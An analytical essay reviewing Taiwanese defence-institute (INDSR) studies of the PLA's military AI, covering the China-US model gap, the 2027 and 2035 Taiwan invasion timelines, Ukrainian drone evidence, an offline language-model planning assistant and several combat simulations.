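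Contracts also let the PLA use engineers who would refuse an officer's salary. One of the startups in Wang's chapter, which sells AI for battlefield awareness and command decisions, drew its core team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, IBM and Tencent. The PLA still needs its own specialists to decide what to buy, test it and keep it running.

### After DeepSeek

The 2023 edition of INDSR's annual assessment described China as trying to catch up. Baidu had released its Ernie model in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Biden administration was tightening its chip bans. China nevertheless kept its 2030 goal.

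In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that performed well and cost little. Nvidia's share price then fell 17 percent in a day. Wang writes that the gap between China and the United States has narrowed quickly since then, especially in large models. She also cites a Chinese count that attributes 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models released by July 2025 to China, though the count does not measure their quality.

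Yet Wang still expects China to follow the United States in the short to medium term. She points to the chip problem, argues that improving an existing product is different from inventing one, and doubts that China can overtake the United States in basic research. Unlike Chai and Hsieh, she sees no great difficulty for China in developing military uses of AI, because it already has the drones, satellite navigation, communications networks and factories.

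Wang wrote about this subject in July 2025, in an article on the PLA's faster integration of AI (解放軍加速 AI 融合應用之評析) for INDSR's biweekly bulletin. Her later chapter cites the article to support the view that the PLA would become much stronger if China mass-produced cheap AI-enabled weapons, such as drone swarms and robot forces. Mass production depends more on factories than on having the best AI model, and by Wang's figures China holds about 80 percent of the world market for civilian drones.

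As of late 2026, her forecast looks more accurate than the pessimistic half of Chai and Hsieh's. The strongest public models are still American, so all three were right that China would remain behind, but the best Chinese models are only months behind.

American controls therefore did not stop China from developing advanced AI. China may still be short of chips, though, because no one can tell from a model's score whether its developer trained it on Chinese processors, imported ones or ones rented abroad. A shortage could also limit how many copies of a good model China can run at once, which would matter if the PLA wanted one in every headquarters.

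### From a good model to a working weapon

The PLA can download a civilian model the day it comes out, but the developer may not have built it for war. The PLA could train the model further, but would still have to connect it to sensors and weapons, protect it from jamming and teach troops when to trust it.

Wang's June 2026 report on the Beijing military expo describes what companies say their military AI can do. The May expo had more than 550 exhibitors and, for the first time, a separate area for AI and large models. A research institute of the state group CETC presented a military model that recognizes and labels targets. The private company Yuanting showed software that produces several battle plans within seconds. Other exhibitors offered a shoulder-launched drone that uses a camera and infrared imaging to chase other drones.

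Wang focuses mostly on "embodied" AI, which runs inside a drone or robot so that the machine can keep fighting after it loses contact with headquarters. She concludes that private companies have offered partial solutions but that PLA units will not receive them for some time. Her evidence comes largely from the arms fair's organizers and Chinese state media, and companies at the fair have an incentive to exaggerate. If she still thinks the systems aren't ready, they probably aren't, at least among the products on public display.

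Some of the work may be secret. Wang noticed that the organizers published no news report on the conference's forum on "agile" command and control, and she suggests they may not have wanted outsiders to learn how the PLA uses AI in command. Her suspicion is reasonable, but there could be a more ordinary reason for the missing report.

The PLA displayed armed ground robots, drone aircraft and a very large unmanned underwater vehicle at its parade in September 2025, but observers cannot judge from a parade how much these machines do without an operator. Wang acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell how far the PLA's use of AI has progressed. She expects friction between startups, which work quickly and tolerate mistakes, and the large state arms groups, which protect their own interests.

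How quickly the PLA overcomes such problems may matter more than the remaining gap between Chinese and American models. Suppose China develops a capability six months after the United States, but the PLA takes four years to bring it into service and the American military takes five. PLA units would then have it six months before American units. If the PLA took six years, its units would have it a year and a half after American units.

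## What INDSR authors expect for a war over Taiwan

Chai and Hsieh expect China to remain behind the United States in military AI in the short term, but they call three-way integration a serious and growing military challenge to Taiwan. These judgments are consistent because Taiwan faces the PLA's improvement directly, whatever happens to the gap with the United States. Suppose a mobile missile launcher needs 30 minutes to fire, pack up and drive away. If new software cuts the time the PLA needs to find and hit it from an hour to 20 minutes, the crew is in far more danger, even if American software could do the same in five. The American lead protects Taiwan only if American forces join the war or Beijing fears that they will.

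Chai and Hsieh do not develop this argument. They give their judgment on Taiwan in the last sentence of their conclusion, a sentence that also covers the rest of the Asia-Pacific, and they offer no scenario or date. Wang forecasts that mass-produced drone swarms would strengthen the PLA even if China trails the United States. This matters especially for Taiwan, because short-range drones that could not reach an American fleet far out in the Pacific might still cross the Taiwan Strait.

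### More ways to attack

Chen, Chang and Wu (2022) argue in *Modernization of Weapons and Equipment in the Xi Jinping Era* that China will have more options for invading Taiwan as it integrates mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in its weapons. All three wrote for INDSR's journal from outside the institute. Chen Jing-ping and Wu Yu-fang came from the Taiwanese army's training and doctrine command, and Chang I-chih came from the National Defense University.

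INDSR authors list six PLA capabilities that threaten Taiwan: surveillance, blockade, missile and air strikes, amphibious landing, keeping foreign forces away, and support from satellites and networks. They think the PLA could already impose a partial blockade on Taiwan's main ports, airports and shipping routes. In a landing, they expect it to seek control of the air, the sea and the electromagnetic spectrum first, then send amphibious ships and requisitioned merchant vessels.

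None of the six descriptions mentions AI, although Chen and colleagues present these capabilities as results of three-way integration. The descriptions refer to satellites, spy ships, missiles, bombers, landing brigades and the Beidou navigation system, and drones appear only as one of several means of surveillance. An analyst could have drawn up much the same list from the PLA's ordinary growth without ever having heard of intelligentized warfare.

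AI has a larger role in their account of how these forces might work together. A 2018 article in *PLA Daily* criticized the PLA for having hard fingers but a soft fist, meaning that its individual weapons were good but its combined system was weak. A landing would test this weakness because the missile force, air force, navy and army would have to act in the right order. Chen and colleagues think AI could help by sorting information and controlling unmanned machines, but they do not estimate how much this would strengthen an invasion.

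They also name unmanned boats and a series of robotic fish, citing Taiwanese newspaper reports from 2017 and 2018, without explaining what these would do in a war. They acknowledge in their introduction that China conceals its weapons research and that its descriptions of intelligentization may mix propaganda with real progress. They still rely mainly on Chinese texts, as Chai and Hsieh do.

### Why 2035

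Chen and colleagues do not predict when China might attack. Chi, Chieh and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Situation Special Edition*, choose 2035 as the year Taiwan should prepare for. The full issue is restricted, but INDSR's website has a public version, dated 25 December 2025, with the foreword, the opening of each chapter and the abstracts.

Chi Le-yi, an INDSR specialist on the Chinese military, wrote the chapter on the threat. Chi starts from a three-step plan that Xi revised in December 2019:

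- By 2027, the PLA should reach its centenary goal, which includes stronger strategic deterrence and a better system for joint operations.
- By 2035, it should have basically modernized, with informatization basically complete and "major progress" in intelligentization.
- By mid-century, it should have modernized fully and become a world-class force.

According to Chi, Xi also told the PLA to prepare for "informatized and intelligentized warfare" and to basically complete this task by 2035. Chi cites a 2023 handbook on Xi's military thought from the Central Military Commission's political work department. If the handbook reflects the current guideline, official policy had already gone further than Chai and Hsieh thought when they wrote that China might one day add intelligentized war to the guideline.

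Chi concludes that 2035 begins a period of high risk, when these capabilities would be mature enough for an invasion and for keeping American forces out. But the plan calls only for major progress in intelligentization by then. China's defense ministry used the same words about informatization in 2020, and the PLA has given itself until 2035 to basically finish informatization. So even if everything goes to plan, the force Chi fears in 2035 will still be mostly informatized, with some AI added.

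Chi also relies on a 2014 lecture by Liu Jixian, a former vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Liu wanted China to avoid a collision, an early showdown or a direct military confrontation with the United States, and to seek stable relations for another "10 to 20 years or even longer". Chi counts from the date of the lecture to get 2024 to 2034 or later. This is weak support for a date because "even longer" sets no limit and an officer's 2014 lecture does not bind Xi in 2035. Chi acknowledges that Beijing has published no timetable for unification.

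The other chapters do not independently confirm the 2035 date, because the project adopted it at its start in late 2024, before its members wrote their chapters. Chieh Chung, who wrote about Taiwan's response, takes the date from a draft of Chi's chapter, on the grounds that the PLA needs ten more years of reform to overcome its internal problems. Tang Ming-hua, a retired Taiwanese major general at INDSR, explains in a footnote that 2035 refers to what the PLA will be able to do, not to what Beijing intends. The editor, Yen Tieh-lin, adds that the year suits the Taiwanese military's ten-year planning cycle. The year is sensible for planning, but the chapters' agreement on it is not evidence that an attack is more likely then than in 2032 or 2038.

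### The disagreement over 2027

The Pentagon attaches more importance to 2027. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, it wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Chi Le-yi thinks the 2027 centenary goal is mainly about fixing the PLA's internal weaknesses and does not set a date for taking the island by force.

Chi's reading and the Pentagon's are closer than they look. In the Chinese text, Chi writes that the work up to 2027 also includes preparing well for the use of force against Taiwan. The Pentagon describes what Beijing expects its forces to be able to do, without predicting that they will attack or that they would win. Chi and the Pentagon disagree about when the preparations will be good enough. Chi thinks the PLA still has serious problems after a decade of reform. In her June 2026 report on the Beijing arms fair,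 Wang likewise expects units to wait some time for the AI systems on display.

But Beijing could start a war before its AI program was finished if its leaders thought that missiles, ships and a blockade were enough. A delay in that program is therefore only weak reassurance about 2027.

### What evidence from combat there is

Chi Le-yi says China's September 2025 parade showed the basic form of an intelligentized force, but a parade is weak evidence of what the machines can do by themselves. Most INDSR work on the subject has the same weakness, because it infers future performance from articles, parades and trade fairs.

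Yen recounts that the 2035 project team planned to test several scenarios in wargames, but lost members after personnel changes and turned to published documents instead. The team would have had to state how it thought a war would unfold to run the wargames, though the results would not have shown how PLA units perform.

The closest combat evidence comes from Ukraine. *AI and Modern Warfare* (AI 人工智慧與現代戰爭), an article in INDSR's October 2025 issue on wargaming, cites an American study of Ukrainian drones. The study found that software that navigates by itself and stays locked on a target raised the drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This gain would matter greatly in the Taiwan Strait, where jamming could cut the link between a drone and its operator.

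These results are good evidence that AI can improve a weapon, but much weaker evidence about the PLA. Ukrainian units fight every day, discover what fails and report it to the manufacturer, whereas the PLA has no war in which to do this. It may learn some of the lessons secondhand. The same article reports, citing the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, that Russia shares its combat experience with China and that the two are developing an automated command system called Sword for amphibious operations. Sword is the most direct link between faster command and a landing in these INDSR publications. But automated command does not necessarily involve AI, and the article gives no exercise results.

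### What they want Taiwan to do

Chieh believes that Taiwan's forces could have defeated an invasion in the Strait before 1999 but are becoming less and less likely to do so. Chieh thinks their aim until 2035 should be to prevent the PLA from occupying the whole island quickly. One of Chieh's ten recommendations is to use AI to make Taiwan's forces much more efficient in combat. Most of the others concern organization, personnel and conventional forces, which is consistent with a threat that comes mostly from the PLA's size and ordinary modernization.

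Tang compared the military command systems of eight countries, including the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Russia, by four features: the legal basis of command, how well the services work together, how smoothly the system moves from peace to war, and how it trains and promotes joint officers. Tang recommends a permanent joint operations command with clear legal authority. The separate services would concentrate on training and equipping forces, and the joint command would use them in operations.

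The public abstract of Tang's chapter does not mention AI, but the proposal affects what AI could achieve. Faster software would help Taiwan little if officers still had to work out who may choose among the plans it produces, just as it would help the PLA little under its centralized command.

Chi Tung-yun (Chi Tung-tun in INDSR's English text), a military commentator who teaches at Feng Chia University, argues that Taiwan's military has only scattered AI projects, with no overall strategy and no single institution in charge. Chi proposes a three-year plan that draws on the experience of countries such as the United States, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. Chi recommends that Taiwan hire specialists early, set up a dedicated AI unit, and build the cloud services, data centers and communications links that military AI needs.

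A second chapter by the same author gives Taiwan's shrinking pool of recruits as another reason for this. In 2022, the government forecast that the working-age share of the population would fall from 70.3 percent that year to 67 percent in 2027, and the armed forces had filled less than 90 percent of their posts. Automation could let smaller crews operate weapons and relieve staff officers of routine work. Taiwan would therefore have good reason to adopt military AI even if the PLA's own program fell short.

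A three-year program that began at the start of 2027 would end just before 2030, in time for Chi Le-yi's period of high risk but too late for the end of 2027.

### An offline assistant for planners

INDSR has built one small tool of this kind, Hsieh's offline language-model assistant, which is the subject of the first article in INDSR's wargaming issue. Hsieh used only open-source, non-Chinese software. The assistant runs the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a computer whose graphics card has just 6 gigabytes of memory.

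Hsieh gave the model standing instructions to act as a professional assistant, reason in steps, explain each step, compare options before answering, and not invent facts. Hsieh also added a library of 128 government reports, think-tank studies and military journal articles. A program divides these texts into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a planner asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model with the question. Hsieh compares this to an open-book exam.

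The test material came from a fictional invasion of Taiwan that the Chinese magazine *Naval and Merchant Ships* published in 2020. Hsieh compared the bare model, the model with instructions, and the model with both instructions and library on three tasks:

- **Judging the attacker's intentions.** The bare model justified its answer with false claims about Taiwan's geography. The instructions produced a more careful comparison of options, and the full system came closest to the magazine's plan.
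- **Filling gaps in a scenario.** The bare model left out important preparations. The full system included them all and also considered supplies and foreign intervention.
- **Planning a defense against missiles.** Hsieh ran each plan repeatedly in a commercial combat simulator. The bare model's plan protected the most sites at first but used up its interceptors too early. With instructions alone, the system saved ammunition but lost more sites, while the full system found a better balance.

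Hsieh concludes that the instructions and library make the model more useful for military planning. This is plausible, but the tests are too weak to show by how much. In the first task, answers scored higher for agreeing with a magazine's scenario. Hsieh suspects that the magazine published it partly as psychological warfare, so agreement with it may not show that the model can predict what the PLA would do. The library also contained Chinese journal articles on similar operations, so the full system may have matched the magazine because both drew on the same ideas.

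The missile task has a different flaw, because the bare model did not receive the instructions in which Hsieh listed the available defensive choices. Its crude plan may therefore reflect missing information more than poor judgment. Hsieh also gives no figures for how many sites survived or how much ammunition remained. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but Hsieh describes only one answer from each version of the system.

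However, the experiment used a small model on modest hardware, and open models have improved a lot since. A planner who repeated it today would probably get better answers from all three versions. The library might then matter less for general military knowledge, but the planner would still need it for facts missing from public models' training data.

### What the simulations depend on

In the same issue, Lin Chuan-kai and Tsai Cheng-han used a combat simulator to study combined drone and anti-ship missile attacks on a warship. The attack succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of runs when decoy drones went first, followed by attack drones and then missiles, but in only 4 to 12 percent when everything arrived at once.

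The ship shot down about the same share of incoming weapons either way, an average of 69 percent and 68 percent, but it hit different weapons. When the decoys came first, it used its defenses on them and most of the missiles got through. This complicates the PLA's idea of swarm attrition, because it suggests the order of arrival can matter more than the number of drones.

But the ship in this simulation treated every drone as a threat, and Lin and Tsai left out electronic warfare. A ship whose software could tell decoys from missiles might ignore the decoys and save its ammunition. Target recognition is one of the main uses of military AI, so the advantage Lin and Tsai found could shrink as the PLA's program advances.

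A third study shows how much such results depend on the analyst's settings. Heh Tzeng-yuan, who heads INDSR's division for cyber security and decision-making simulation, compared Taiwan's new M1A2T tank with the older M60A3. The first round showed no difference between them because the simulator gave both the same protection. Heh considered this unrealistic and changed the settings for armor and several other qualities. In the second round, when each type fought without the other, the M1A2T suffered fewer losses. The new settings are probably closer to the truth, but the M1A2T's better armor was Heh's assumption rather than a finding of the simulation.
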